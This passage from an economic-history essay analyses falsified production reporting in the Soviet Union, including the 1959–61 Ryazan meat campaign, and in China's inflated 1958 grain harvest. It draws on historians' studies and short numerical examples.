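Only two of the seven cases reached court, and in one of those the false reports hid a gang that was stripping the factory of its assets. The file shows which excuses prosecutors accepted, but it cannot show how often they gave up, because whoever compiled it may have chosen these cases because they were hard to prosecute.

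Light penalties weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, where an exposed director always lost 2,000 on top of his bonus of 300, a director gained on average by lying if the chance of detection was below 13 percent. Suppose four out of five directors who are caught get a reprimand or transfer that costs them 200, and the fifth loses 2,000. The average loss falls to 560, and directors now gain on average by lying if the chance of detection is below 300/860, or about 35 percent.

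An occasional harsh campaign does not make up for weak routine enforcement if managers think it unlikely to reach them. Harrison cites a 1991 study by the economist Jeffrey Grogger, which found that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Soviet managers faced a small chance of detection, usually followed by a mild penalty, and a remote risk of severe punishment. Harrison also points to experiments in which monitoring reduced cheating but weakened people's own inclination to be honest. If Soviet managers reacted the same way, constant but ineffective checking may have made some of them more willing to lie when they thought nobody would notice.

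### Did medium-sized groups hide best?

A director who falsified a report might need his accountant, a buyer and a district official to support his story. If he had too few accomplices, nobody would vouch for him when an inspector questioned the buyer, but each additional accomplice was another person to keep loyal and share the gains with. Harrison therefore expects medium-sized groups to have been best at hiding fraud, and so to be rare among the frauds that were discovered.

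Harrison counts 37 trials with one or two defendants, six with three to five, and five with six to twelve. The party files contain 39 cases with one or two accused, 34 with three to five, and 14 with more. In the largest, 76 people in Zubova Poliana, a district in Mordovia, knew about a 1960 fraud involving hundreds of livestock and almost a million eggs. They were 39 farm managers, 24 party and government officials and 13 buying agents. Harrison compares the group sizes with a log-normal curve, which has a single hump and a long tail to the right. A statistical test rejects the match for both sets of records, and he concludes that medium-sized groups are missing because they escaped detection.

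Selective reporting could produce the same pattern. If Russian officials reported mainly big, complicated trials, and the smaller republics added many with only one or two defendants, the combined records would contain too many large and small cases and too few in between. Harrison tests this by examining the 30 Russian trials alone. They still show two humps and fail the statistical test, so the mixing of republics cannot be the whole explanation. But the test cannot rule out that Russian officials chose unusually large and unusually small cases, and even less is known about how the control commission chose its cases.

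A more basic problem is that the three groups of trials add up to 48, although there were 59. If the missing 11 belong in the middle group, it contains 17 trials. A rough calculation from Harrison's fitted curve gives about 20 for that group, so the shortage almost disappears. For the party files, the same calculation gives about 28 cases with three to five people, fewer than the 34 he found.

The failed statistical test also doesn't settle whether medium-sized groups were best at hiding fraud. The test is meant for quantities that vary continuously, but defendants come in whole numbers and a great many cases have just one or two. That clumping could make the test fail even if no medium-sized groups were missing. Harrison made his coded data public in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so anyone can recount the trials. In his 2009 version, he warned that he could reach no strong conclusions about undetected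 fraud, and that caution seems right. Medium-sized groups may well have been best at hiding it, but the counts are little evidence that they were.

### What happened to informants

When members of a group covered for one another, Moscow needed an informant. Informants had plenty to report, since nearly everyone in a Soviet enterprise had broken some rule. But Nicholas Lampert, who published two studies of Soviet whistleblowers in the 1980s, found that they gained little and risked a great deal. According to Harrison's summary of Lampert's work, leaders praised informants in principle but failed to protect them. Informants usually complained about colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before anyone in Moscow opened their letters. Lampert found that retaliation was normal and that the authorities knew about it.

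Other workers often disliked informants too. Lampert's imaginary round-table discussion includes the view that informants were "the totalitarians of the piece", who spied on their colleagues for the state. Harrison's account of the Nikolaenko affair, *How One Man Took On the Soviet Mafia*, begins with another passage from the discussion, in which a speaker calls "truth-seeking" an illness and says that some truth-seekers need a medical cure. Officials in Denau had actually sent Nikolaenko to a psychiatric clinic.

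People who exposed false reports could also face retaliatory complaints. A former director named Selivanov reported the prison brick factory near Moscow for counting ungraded bricks, and investigators confirmed that the factory's output report was false. A party member named Osipov then complained to the control commission that Selivanov had slandered the factory's new managers. Osipov did not say what the slander was, and he did not appear when the commission invited him to an interview. The commission rejected his complaint, but Selivanov had still faced an accusation for making a true report.

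The commission increased the danger to informants by sending most petitions back to local authorities, who were sometimes the people the informants had accused. Those who lived far from Moscow had even less reason to write. Harrison suggests that somebody in Iaroslavl, 250 kilometres away, might think a letter worth posting, while somebody in Iakutsk, 4,900 kilometres away, would not.

The theft law of June 1947 also made it a crime not to report certain crimes by others. The historian James Heinzen sees this as an official admission that people were reluctant to inform. The threat of punishment gave them a reason to speak, but it did not protect them from their bosses afterwards.

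### Why leaders tolerated false reports

Experienced managers were scarce, and in Harrison's view Stalin had learned from the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of the late 1930s, how damaging it was to destroy skilled people. A superior who discovered a false report also had trouble judging the motive, since a manager might have lied to cover up theft or to keep his factory running through a shortage. Almost every manager had to break some rules to fulfil the plan. Harsh punishment could deprive the party of a loyal and capable man, but leniency encouraged others to cheat.

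A superior who discovered false reporting could keep the evidence for later use. Russians call such material *kompromat*, or compromising evidence. It made the manager easier to control, and some superiors deliberately promoted people whose secrets they knew. But a manager who went unpunished remained free to falsify his next report. Many superiors were also lenient because they had approved the false figures themselves and a trial might expose them.

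Sometimes the quota itself was too high. Suppose a farm has a quota of 100 tons of grain and can spare only 80. It could deliver the other 20 from its seed grain, but then it would have too little to sow in the spring. If its manager falsely reports delivering the 20 tons, the state is short of grain now, but the farm can still plant its next crop. Unless the leaders lower the quota, the false report may do less harm than strict enforcement. Harrison makes this point about rulers who cannot admit a mistake.

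This argument explains leniency towards managers with impossible quotas, but not towards a brewery that invents one percent of its output to collect a bonus. It also leaves out the people who relied on the figures, such as the workers in eastern Ukraine who never got the potatoes from Ovruch. Toleration works as a safety valve only if somebody who can change the plan knows what the farm really produced, because a leader who believes the false 100 tons has no reason to lower next year's quota.

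By the end of the 1950s, the bodies that should have supplied information about false reports were not doing so. Harrison thinks that the peaks in the party files reflect real increases in fraud. The average loss was higher in years with more cases, by more than 10 percent for each additional case. If investigators had merely become stricter, they would have caught more small frauds and the average loss would have fallen. The commission may have picked the largest frauds from a larger number of complaints, but it did not claim to have been unusually vigilant. In 1961, after the largest of these waves, it admitted that it had received warnings about false reports in agriculture but had neither connected them nor told the party's Central Committee.

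## The Ryazan meat campaign, 1959–1961

The best-known fraud that the control commission overlooked took place in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow with 1.46 million inhabitants. In December 1959 its leaders announced that they had delivered 150,000 tons of meat to the state in one year, about three times the region's quota, but its farms had produced about 60,000 tons.

### A promise to triple deliveries

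Khrushchev wanted Soviet citizens to eat as much meat as Americans by 1965. According to Harrison, this meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Khrushchev needed one region to lead the way, and he chose Ryazan. Aleksei Larionov, its party first secretary since 1948, was a loyal supporter of his farm policies, and official figures showed that the region had tripled its milk yields between 1953 and 1958. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, concludes from officials' later testimony that they had inflated the milk figures too.

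Ryazan's meat quota for 1959 was 51,000 tons, slightly more than the 48,400 tons it had reported for 1958. On 30 December 1958 a regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons. Such a pledge, called a "socialist obligation", came on top of the quota and was nominally voluntary. Larionov telephoned Khrushchev to tell him. Within days a senior party official, Vladimir Mylarshchikov, arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000 tons, supposedly at Khrushchev's request. Larionov announced the new pledge on 3 January, and six days later *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, carried it on the front page.

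A record brought political rewards, which gave Larionov a reason to agree. Khrushchev visited Ryazan in February 1959, praised the pledge and presented the region with the Order of Lenin when the campaign had barely begun. Larionov himself later became a Hero of Socialist Labour. A threshold bonus cannot explain why he agreed, since 75,000 tons would already have taken the region far past its quota. The ratchet effect gave him a reason to promise less.

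### How 60,000 tons became 150,000

Ryazan was supposed to fulfil its first annual plan by June but took almost two months longer. On 1 October it was still 25,000 tons short of fulfilling a second. It then reported 26,300 tons in ten days, and on 13 October its leaders declared the second plan fulfilled.

By then the region did not have enough cattle for a third. Larionov called in the first secretaries of the districts, one of whom, Tsyplakov, later described the meeting. Larionov had prepared two allies, who promised in front of everyone to fulfil the plan. He then called on the others by name, and each agreed, though nobody asked how they would do it.

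A "meat commission" under Zenin, the regional secretary for agriculture, took livestock from farms and households. Another regional secretary remembered its members phoning districts at eleven at night to demand 600 tons by nine the next morning. When Larionov's deputy, Chachin, warned him that they were destroying their reserves by handing over young and underweight cattle, Larionov replied that they had given their word.

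Investigators from the party's bureau for the Russian republic later broke down the 150,000 tons. Ryazan's own farms had produced about 60,000 tons, and the region had bought another 39,500. A further 31,200 tons were cattle that officials had weighed but left on the farms, and 16,800 tons existed only on receipts. The amounts total slightly less than 150,000, partly because the first is rounded.

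Agents legally bought meat in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow's shops and markets, spending 237 million rubles, or about 6,000 rubles a ton. Much of this meat raised Ryazan's total at the expense of other regions. If the meat came from a state shop, the state had bought it twice, as with the Krasnyi Kholm butter.

A rule of August 1959 allowed a farm to have a thin animal weighed for the plan and then keep it for fattening. Only the weight it gained afterwards was supposed to count towards the next year's plan. A bull that weighed 200 kilograms in December and 300 the following June should have added 200 to the first year's total and 100 to the second's. Investigators found that some farms had counted the full weight both times, which would record this bull as 500 kilograms of meat. The totals also included cattle that had never existed.

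Moscow had limited the scheme to 10,000 tons in Ryazan. According to Zenin, Polianskii, the head of the Russian republic's government, got Khrushchev's approval to increase this to 31,200 tons, about a fifth of the reported total.

The 16,800 tons on receipts came from resale and false-receipt schemes like those in other farming districts. Gorlizki thinks the true amount was probably higher.

Several people tried to check the figures. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture found deception on 11 state farms, but Larionov, Chachin and Zenin went to Moscow and got the inquiry stopped. In October the deputy head of the republic's statistical office sent two officials to look into the 26,000 tons that had appeared in ten days. Larionov demanded their recall and got it. When a statistical inspector found irregularities in Sasovo district, Larionov had him dismissed.

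In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the procurement office in Skopin district, wrote to Khrushchev and the party control commission, explaining that farms and village shops had fulfilled the plan within three or four days by trading meat on paper. "What about the meat? Where is the meat?" he asked. Ponomarev, the district's first secretary, held a meeting of 43 people at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. Ponomarev also collected more than 60 signatures on a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down.

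Aristov, the party secretary who supervised the Russian republic, later asked how he could have disbelieved a similar denial from another district when so many comrades had signed it. Having more accomplices made the lie more convincing, as long as they stayed loyal.

### Debt, exposure and Larionov's death

The farms could not afford what they had bought. Harrison quotes figures from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk showing that Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and 350.2 million rubles of debt on 1 October 1960. They expected to earn 491 million rubles that year but to need 1,040 million for expenses and debt repayments. Members of many farms stopped going to work because the farms could not pay them.

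Larionov had promised even more meat for 1960. Gorlizki puts the pledge at 200,000 tons, and Kometchikov (2022), in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, at 180,000 to 200,000. Neither historian says how much the region delivered that year. In early summer Larionov wrote to Zenin from a spa that he was troubled by "the 20,000 tons we owe" on cattle already counted in 1959. He was drinking heavily and often missed work. By midsummer the region could no longer suppress the reports of fraud, and in mid-September Moscow telephoned to arrange his dismissal.

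Accounts differ on when Larionov died. Gorlizki dates his suicide to 22 September 1960, the eve of his dismissal. Kometchikov gives no date but also says that he killed himself soon after learning he would lose his post. Harrison mentions the death after the public scandal of January 1961, which would place it months later, but he covers the whole affair in a few lines and may not have meant to put the events in strict order. The September date fits the events around the dismissal much better. Of the three, only Harrison says that Larionov shot himself.

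Even the leadership's correction of the record contained a false figure. In early December 1960 Polianskii told a closed meeting that Ryazan had really delivered 60,000 tons and had not fulfilled even a second plan. A week later Aristov prepared an account for regional party leaders in which he claimed that Ryazan had fulfilled two plans. Gorlizki sees the claim as an attempt to protect Khrushchev, who had publicly vouched for Larionov.

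The party expelled five leading officials in Ryazan, but prosecutors charged nobody there. Investigations in other regions led to the largest purge of regional first secretaries since Stalin's death. Aristov also lost his post. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, Leonid Brezhnev told him the Ryazan affair was his fault.

### Pressure, enthusiasm or trust

Some historians attribute the scale of the fraud to pressure from Khrushchev and Larionov, whose subordinates did not dare to refuse. Others attribute it to the enthusiasm of the time, when leaders were promising a communist society of plenty and enthusiastic officials invented statistics. Gorlizki thinks neither is enough to explain why hundreds of people risked signing false documents. He thinks they did so because they trusted one another. By trust he means a reasoned expectation that someone will cooperate in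 unforeseeable circumstances, even when that person could gain by backing out.

Larionov had spent a decade building such relationships. Of the 18 district first secretaries he relied on most in 1956, 15 were still in their posts in May 1960. He boasted that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. Some remained loyal when he could no longer protect them. On 15 September 1960, seven district first secretaries met secretly in a wood outside the city to draft an appeal on his behalf.

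Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region that supplied Moscow. Kirov's first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with beating Ryazan and bullied his officials at least as harshly as his Ryazan counterpart did, but he also dismissed them constantly. Kirov had 42 districts, and 40 district first secretaries lost their posts in 1954 and 1955. Another 42 lost theirs over the next four years.

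| Tons of meat, 1959 | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought by the region | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle weighed but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| False receipts | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Buying meat was legal and carried little risk, and the two regions bought similar amounts. They differed greatly in their use of methods for which officials needed protection, as Gorlizki's explanation predicts.

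Gorlizki does not say how much Kirov had pledged for 1959, so it may have had a smaller shortfall to cover that year. In 1960 it pledged an impossible 180,000 tons, but its false receipts for the first half of the year totaled no more than 895 tons. The 1960 figures are better evidence for his view, although Ryazan had been under the greatest strain in the last three months of its campaign, and Kirov's campaign was already collapsing by the summer.

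The figures for individual districts support him only moderately. The five districts with the most false receipts all had first secretaries close to Larionov. Together they reported 41,146 tons of meat, of which 6,343 tons, or 15 percent, existed only on receipts. If the regional total was 150,000 tons, the share in the other districts was about 10 percent. Two of the five had shares slightly below that, so they rank in the top five partly because they reported so much meat. In Sasovo and Spassk the share was over 20 percent, and Larionov's closest allies may well have been the reason. But the comparison is imperfect, because he also had loyal secretaries in about a dozen of the other districts.

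Khlevniuk's *The Economy of Illusions* (2011) treats cheating as part of command planning and as a way for lower levels to adapt to it. This fits Ryazan, where officials remembered false milk figures from about 1954, long before anyone asked for three times the planned amount of meat. Larionov's network had therefore practised on smaller frauds, but it did not face a gap that only a very large fraud could close until the pledge of 150,000 tons.

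### The same campaign in Tula

Neighbouring Tula had no comparable fraud, although its leaders made much the same promises. In 1959 they pledged to double meat production. They sold the state 32 percent more than in 1958, according to Kometchikov, and admitted that they had fulfilled only 73 percent of the pledge. They then promised three annual plans' worth of meat, or 147,000 tons, for 1960. A district secretary recalled that the organisers called for a show of hands at a conference, and that voting against was dangerous.

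Tula also set up a meat commission. Its farms bought pigs as far away as Bashkiria, near the Urals, and many slaughtered their main herds. Local officials banned the sale of meat in many markets, and from October the shops had none. Regional leaders discredited auditors who criticised them and had two removed. But by the end of the year the region had delivered only 62,500 tons, about 42 percent of its pledge, and it did not claim to have delivered the rest. Judging by official documents, false additions came to no more than a few hundred tons.

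Tula's leaders may have been more honest because they were less likely to get away with lying. Their attempt to fulfill three plans ended in December 1960, when Moscow was already investigating other regions. But they had also admitted missing their 1959 pledge, while newspapers were celebrating Ryazan. The official documents may understate the fraud, since Tula's officials kept one set of figures for themselves and another for their superiors. Even so, Tula behaved very differently from Ryazan by openly reporting a shortfall of more than 80,000 tons.

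Ryazan was therefore exceptional in how much meat it falsely reported, but not in its impossible pledge or in the harm it did to its farms. Kometchikov traces both campaigns to a shortage of machinery and investment, which local leaders tried to make up for by giving orders. In December 1959 machines did only 14 percent of the milking on Tula's collective farms. That year the region asked the agriculture ministry for an extra 17.7 million rubles for farm buildings and got 5 million.

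Tula's first secretary, Khvorostukhin, lost his post and became ambassador to Mongolia, but most of the officials below him kept their jobs. In Ryazan, almost the whole leadership was dismissed. Kometchikov considers the Tula outcome typical of the surrounding regions and the Ryazan dismissals an anomaly.

### Was cheating constant?

The difference between Ryazan and its neighbours matters for Nove's law of "equal cheating", which let Western economists trust Soviet growth rates even if they distrusted the totals. Suppose real output grows by 6 percent a year, from 100 to 106, and managers always add 5 percent. Reported output then rises from 105 to 111.3, which is also 6 percent. If managers instead add 10 percent in the second year, reported output rises to 116.6 and growth appears to be 11 percent. If they return to adding 5 percent in the third year, growth appears to fall to about 1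 percent, although real output still grew by 6 percent.

The economist Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that the law occupied an "unmerited throne". Harrison agrees that economists had accepted it because it was convenient and they had nothing better. The party cases he studied came in three waves, in 1943–1944, 1947–1952 and 1957–1961. The largest peak was in 1960, and after each peak the number of cases fell almost to zero.

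Unequal cheating distorts long-run growth rates less than single-year rates. In the example above, reported growth over the two years together is correct. Ryazan alone could not distort the national figures much, because it overstated its production by about 90,000 tons, roughly 1 percent of the 8 million tons that the whole country delivered before the campaign. The greater risk to the national figures came from many regions inflating their reports in the same year. Published Soviet meat production was slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959, which suggests that statisticians removed at least some of the false output. Harrison doubts that they removed all of it, and they never revised published figures.

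### Copying or rising quotas

The largest wave of false reporting came when the Soviet economy was growing more steadily than ever before, so supply shocks should have pushed fewer managers into fraud. Harrison therefore suggests that managers copied one another, judging the risk by what their neighbours got away with. The director in the earlier example gains by lying if the chance of detection is below 13 percent. If he puts it at 20 percent, he reports honestly. After seeing several neighbours get away with false reports, he may lower his estimate to 10 percent and start lying, even though his quota has not changed. Harrison compares the result to a financial bubble, because people kept accepting promises of meat until it became clear that the meat did not exist.

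Rising quotas are a simpler explanation, at least for 1960. Harrison measures stability by the growth of the whole economy, and a demand that one region triple its meat deliveries would hardly show up in that figure. In his own model of a manager's effort, a higher quota leads to more false output even without copying.

But higher targets alone cannot explain why Kirov and Tula falsified so little. Imitation does not explain it either, since both regions followed Ryazan closely. In February 1960 Tula's leaders even circulated a confidential party memorandum on how Ryazan had organised its campaign. They certainly copied the pledge. Pcheliakov later said he had found it hard to restrain himself when Kostroma and Tula were going for three plans and Gorky for 2.6.

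In the meat campaign, copying seems to have worked mainly by raising targets. Regional leaders did not need to know that Ryazan's figures were false to feel that they had to match them. Copying of the fraud itself may have mattered more elsewhere, such as among the Leningrad breweries that traded malt in 1960, which had no meat to deliver. The party files are not enough to settle the question because they omit the quotas of managers who faced the same pressure and reported honestly.

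In May 1961 a government decree set a penalty of up to three years in prison for false accounting, much milder than the ten-year sentences some managers had received in 1946 and 1947. The control commission's files on false reports end in 1962, too soon to show whether the decree had any lasting effect.

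## How China's grain figures were inflated in 1958

On 18 December 1958, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, reported that China had doubled its grain harvest in a year, from 185 million tons to about 375 million. The national statistical bureau later put the 1958 harvest at 200 million tons, according to Luo's study of grain production and sales from 1958 to 1962, *一九五八年至一九六二年粮食产销的几个问题* (2006). Later statistics also put the 1957 harvest at about 195 million tons rather than 185 million, so the real increase was only about 2.5 percent.

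Chinese officials reported impossibly large harvests in 1958, whereas Soviet managers who lied about fulfilling the plan usually claimed only a percent or two more than their quota. The rewards on offer explain much of this difference.

### Rewards for the highest claim

In November 1957 Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Early the next year he attacked the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun, who both wanted slower growth, until they publicly confessed their mistakes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials learned from such cases. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan province, lost his post because he was cautious about Mao's policies. Ke Qingshi, who supported them enthusiastically, rose to the Politburo. So did Li Jingquan, the party leader of Sichuan. Dong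 Fu writes in *麦苗青菜花黄* that Mao valued Li for the large amounts of grain his province sent elsewhere.

Lower officials who reported shortages risked arrest as well as the loss of their posts. In 1958 the head of Zhenyuan county, in the northwestern province of Gansu, and his deputy truthfully reported a severe grain shortage. The authorities declared them a counter-revolutionary clique and arrested 1,503 people, 333 of whom died in prison, according to Zhao's (2000) history of the statistical system during the Great Leap, *躍進型「統計」體制的形成及其後果*.

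Mao also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete. Unlike a bonus for meeting a quota, a competition gives officials a reason to report more than 100 percent of it. If two neighbouring counties harvest the same amount and one exaggerates by a quarter, the other looks backward unless it exaggerates by more, and the first must then raise its claim again. The only limit is what their superiors will accept, and in 1958 those superiors were themselves competing with other provinces.

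Some officials knew their claims were false. Xushui county in Hebei claimed to have grown single cabbages weighing 250 kilograms. *Hyping The Numbers* (2005), an English translation of a Chinese account, reports that when someone asked the county's party secretary whether such things were possible, he admitted they were not and explained, "We are finished if we don't follow the line."

### The record fields

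Officials called a record yield a "sputnik", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched in October 1957. They measured yields in *jin* (half a kilogram) per *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare), so one jin per mu is 7.5 kilograms per hectare. Fan and colleagues list the main claims of 1958. The last column of the table compares them with that year's average yields in Luo's later statistics, which were 118 jin per mu for wheat and 342 for rice.

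| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Claimed jin per mu | Tons per hectare | Multiple of real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 2,015 | 15 | 17 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 4,353 | 33 | 37 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 5,103 | 38 | 43 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 | 73 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 | 177 |

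The Guangdong claim amounts to 45 kilograms of rice per square metre. Even the first wheat claim was about four times the average yield in Denmark, then the highest in the world. This multiple is based on a comparison in the Chinese press, which Jones and Poleman quoted in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China* (1962).

Sources differ on some of the claimed yields. Luo gives the first wheat claim as 2,105 jin, from five mu of land. *Hyping The Numbers* reports a later rice claim of 130,000 jin. Its figures need some caution, though, because it also reports wheat claims reaching 80,000 jin, more than nine times the highest claim that Fan and colleagues list.

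The first claim came from Sputnik, a farm cooperative in Suiping county, Henan. Five days later the *People's Daily* reported that another brigade of the same cooperative had harvested 3,530 jin per mu. That plot had reportedly yielded 750 jin per mu the year before, and it covered only 2.9 mu, about a fifth of a hectare, which made the harvest easy to stage. Mao sent an aide, Chen Boda, to Suiping to study its success. Chen said nothing when an old villager told him that people had cut the wheat on many mu and put it all on one.

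Zhao writes that officials produced most of the record grain yields of 1958 by merging fields. In Sui county, Hubei, for example, a township transplanted the rice from 9.75 mu into one field and reported a yield of 60,000 jin per mu.

But merging fields can explain only a small part of that figure. At the national average of 342 jin per mu, the 9.75 mu would have held about 3,300 jin of rice. Even at three times that yield, the total would have been about 10,000 jin. To get 60,000 jin per mu from an average crop, the township would have had to pack all of it into about 37 square metres. If the field was any larger, somebody must also have invented most of the weight or weighed the same grain several times.

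Officials created other records entirely on paper. In Shouzhang county, Shandong, they calculated a yield of 30,000 jin per mu by multiplying the number of plants in a densely planted mu by the yield of one plant. This method greatly overstates the yield if the plant comes from an ordinary field, because crowded plants each get less light and soil and produce less grain. In Pingjiang county, Hunan, officials swapped a high yield for 1957 with a low one for 1958.

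The villagers who carried the wheat and replanted the rice could have exposed the fraud. In *“卫星”是如何上天的*, a study of the village officials behind these claims, Lu argues that the state had violated peasants' property rights so often that the peasants no longer cared and went along with whatever the officials wanted. Fear may explain their silence equally well, given what happened in Zhenyuan.

### From the village to Beijing

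The record plots were too small to affect the national total directly. If a mu in Guangdong really had yielded 60,437 jin, it would have added 30 tons to a harvest of 200 million tons. The records mattered because they raised the yields officials thought they had to report for ordinary land.

Jones and Poleman describe the common trick of reporting a demonstration plot's yield as the average for all the land. Suppose a commune has 50,000 mu that yield an average of 200 jin each, or 5,000 tons of grain in all, and its best ten mu yield 400 jin each. If the commune reports 400 jin as its average, its reported harvest doubles to 10,000 tons, even though it measured the ten mu honestly.

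The commune's figure then went up through the county, prefecture and province. By August 1959, according to official figures that Jones and Poleman cite, an average production team had about 40 households, a production brigade about 240 and a commune about 5,000. The first wheat records are older than this structure, since the party set up most of the communes between August and October 1958. Any exaggeration in one level's reports became part of the next level's total.

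A small exaggeration at every level can therefore produce a very large one at the top. As an illustration, suppose that the country's teams harvest 200 million tons and that teams, brigades, communes, counties and provinces each add 13.4 percent. The teams report 227 million tons, the brigades 257 million, the communes 292 million, the counties 331 million and the provinces 375 million:

200 × 1.134⁵ ≈ 375

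In this example, each official added 13.4 percent to the figure he received, and the total almost doubled. If each level had added 13.4 percent of the real harvest instead of an already exaggerated figure, the total would have been 334 million.

At the Lushan conference of party leaders in 1959, Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan, told the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, how his province had arrived at its grain figures for 1958. Superiors rejected the first report as unrealistic, and then the second. After several attempts, the lower officials worked out that their superiors wanted a false number and supplied one. In his account, the higher levels did not inflate the figures themselves.

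In *亳县农业“卫星”经验汇集官修记*, Liang recalls his time as deputy head of the county government's office in Bo county, Anhui. In the autumn of 1958 the province and the prefecture pressed every county to announce record yields for all kinds of crops. They organised people to look for records and criticised officials as right-wing until records appeared. The county then compiled its successes in a book, which Liang helped to review, and sent copies to its superiors and to the villages. The book thus served as written proof of the high yields its superiors had demanded, and as a model for other villages to match.

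In Beijing the total grew long before farmers had finished the harvest. Luo's sources give its progress:

- In February 1958 the plan for the year was 196 million tons, and in March the leaders raised it to 216 million.
- In July the agriculture ministry announced that the summer harvest was 69 percent larger than in 1957.
- In August the grain ministry used this increase, along with reports that the early rice crop had doubled, to predict more than 300 million tons for the year. Officials considered this prediction conservative.
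- After a Politburo meeting that month, the state news agency gave the expected harvest as 300 to 350 million tons, and at the end of September as more than 350 million.

These were forecasts for crops that were still growing, based on exaggerated reports of crops already gathered. Some of the autumn crop rotted in the fields because the government had sent millions of farm workers to make iron and steel. Luo cites an estimate that the country lost 10 to 15 percent of its output this way. On a harvest of 200 million tons, that is at most about 30 million tons, so the losses explain only a small part of the 175 million tons that were reported but did not exist.

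### What the provinces reported

Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported to Beijing for 1958 with their real output, which they take from later provincial statistics. All 22 had exaggerated, by amounts ranging from 13.4 percent in Jilin, in the industrial northeast, to 307.8 percent in Shandong, which reported about four times its real harvest. Together they reported 417 million tons and produced 186 million.

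| Province | Reported (million tons) | Real (million tons) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 169% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 103% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tons (45 billion jin), and Sichuan and Hunan both reported exactly twice that. Four provinces that had weighed their grain would be unlikely to get the same total, so they probably chose or accepted a round number that sounded ambitious enough. If so, their different rates of over-reporting are weak evidence of how honest each province was. Hebei's rate was higher than Jiangsu's because it claimed the same total from a smaller harvest.

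Henan, which lost a cautious leader and produced the first wheat record, over-reported its grain output by 177 percent, less than Shandong, Yunnan, Gansu or Guangdong. Sichuan, whose leader Li Jingquan had a reputation as an enthusiast, exaggerated by less than the 22-province average of about 125 percent. Promotions and dismissals at the top seem to have affected the whole country, but they do not explain much of the variation between provinces.

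### Why Beijing's discount failed

The leaders treated the figures they received with some caution. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, and Liao Luyan of the agriculture ministry sent the Central Committee a harvest estimate of 425 million tons. They said the provinces had already reduced the figures from prefectures and counties, generally by 10 to 30 percent. They acknowledged that some places exaggerated their harvests but said others concealed part of theirs. They wrote that even on a cautious view the harvest was at least 375 million tons, and that the government could publish that number. According to *Hyping The Numbers*, Mao settled on 375 million after meetings at which others had argued for 450 or 500 million.

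In 1958 exaggeration was far more common than concealment, but Tan had no measurement from which he could have learned this. His point about concealment was reasonable, since farms had a motive to hide grain that the state might take.

He did know the sizes of the provinces' cuts, which show how inflated the reports already were. If 425 million tons remained after cuts of 10 to 30 percent, the prefectures and counties had reported between about 470 and 610 million, or roughly two to three times the real harvest. The provinces had therefore removed much less than the lower levels had added. Beijing then cut the figure by another 12 percent, from 425 to 375 million, but matching the real harvest of about 200 million would have required a cut of 53 percent.

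A cut of the right size would still have gone wrong if Beijing had applied it to every province equally. Suppose two provinces each produce 100 tons. One exaggerates like Shandong and reports 407.8, and the other exaggerates like Jilin and reports 113.4. Beijing somehow learns that the true total is 200 and scales both reports down by the same proportion:

407.8 × 200 / 521.2 ≈ 156

113.4 × 200 / 521.2 ≈ 44

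The total is now correct, but the figures for both provinces are badly wrong. The more honest province appears to have had a disastrous harvest, while the less honest one appears to have a surplus, so Beijing may ask the less honest one to deliver grain it does not have.

If Beijing had reduced all 22 provincial grain reports for 1958 by the same proportion to reach the correct total of 186 million tons, it would have credited Shandong with 22 million tons when it produced 12 million, and Jilin with 2.7 million when it produced 5.3 million. To correct each province's figure, Beijing needed to know how much that province had exaggerated, which it could learn only through independent checks.

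A predictable discount also encourages more exaggeration. If county officials expect the province to take 30 percent off their reports, they must report 143 tons to get credit for the 100 their farms produced. An honest report of 100 would count as 70. Once many officials inflate their reports this way, the province has good reason to increase the discount, which leaves honest officials with even less credit.

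Fan and colleagues relate the reports to a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a worker slants his report towards what his supervisor already believes. A rational supervisor in this model allows for the slant, so although he loses information, his decisions are not biased. The two-province example fits the model, because the errors of 56 tons cancel out. But Beijing's actual decisions were biased, since it overestimated the total by 175 million tons. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao wanted the reports to be true and therefore allowed for too little exaggeration.

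At a meeting in Wuchang in November 1958, Mao told officials to be honest, but he also said that refusing to believe the false figures at all would be "opportunism", a serious political accusation. Tan could therefore propose a moderate reduction in the reported figures. A reduction of more than half would have meant that the Great Leap had hardly increased the harvest, and few officials would have risked telling Mao that.

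### Who controlled the statisticians

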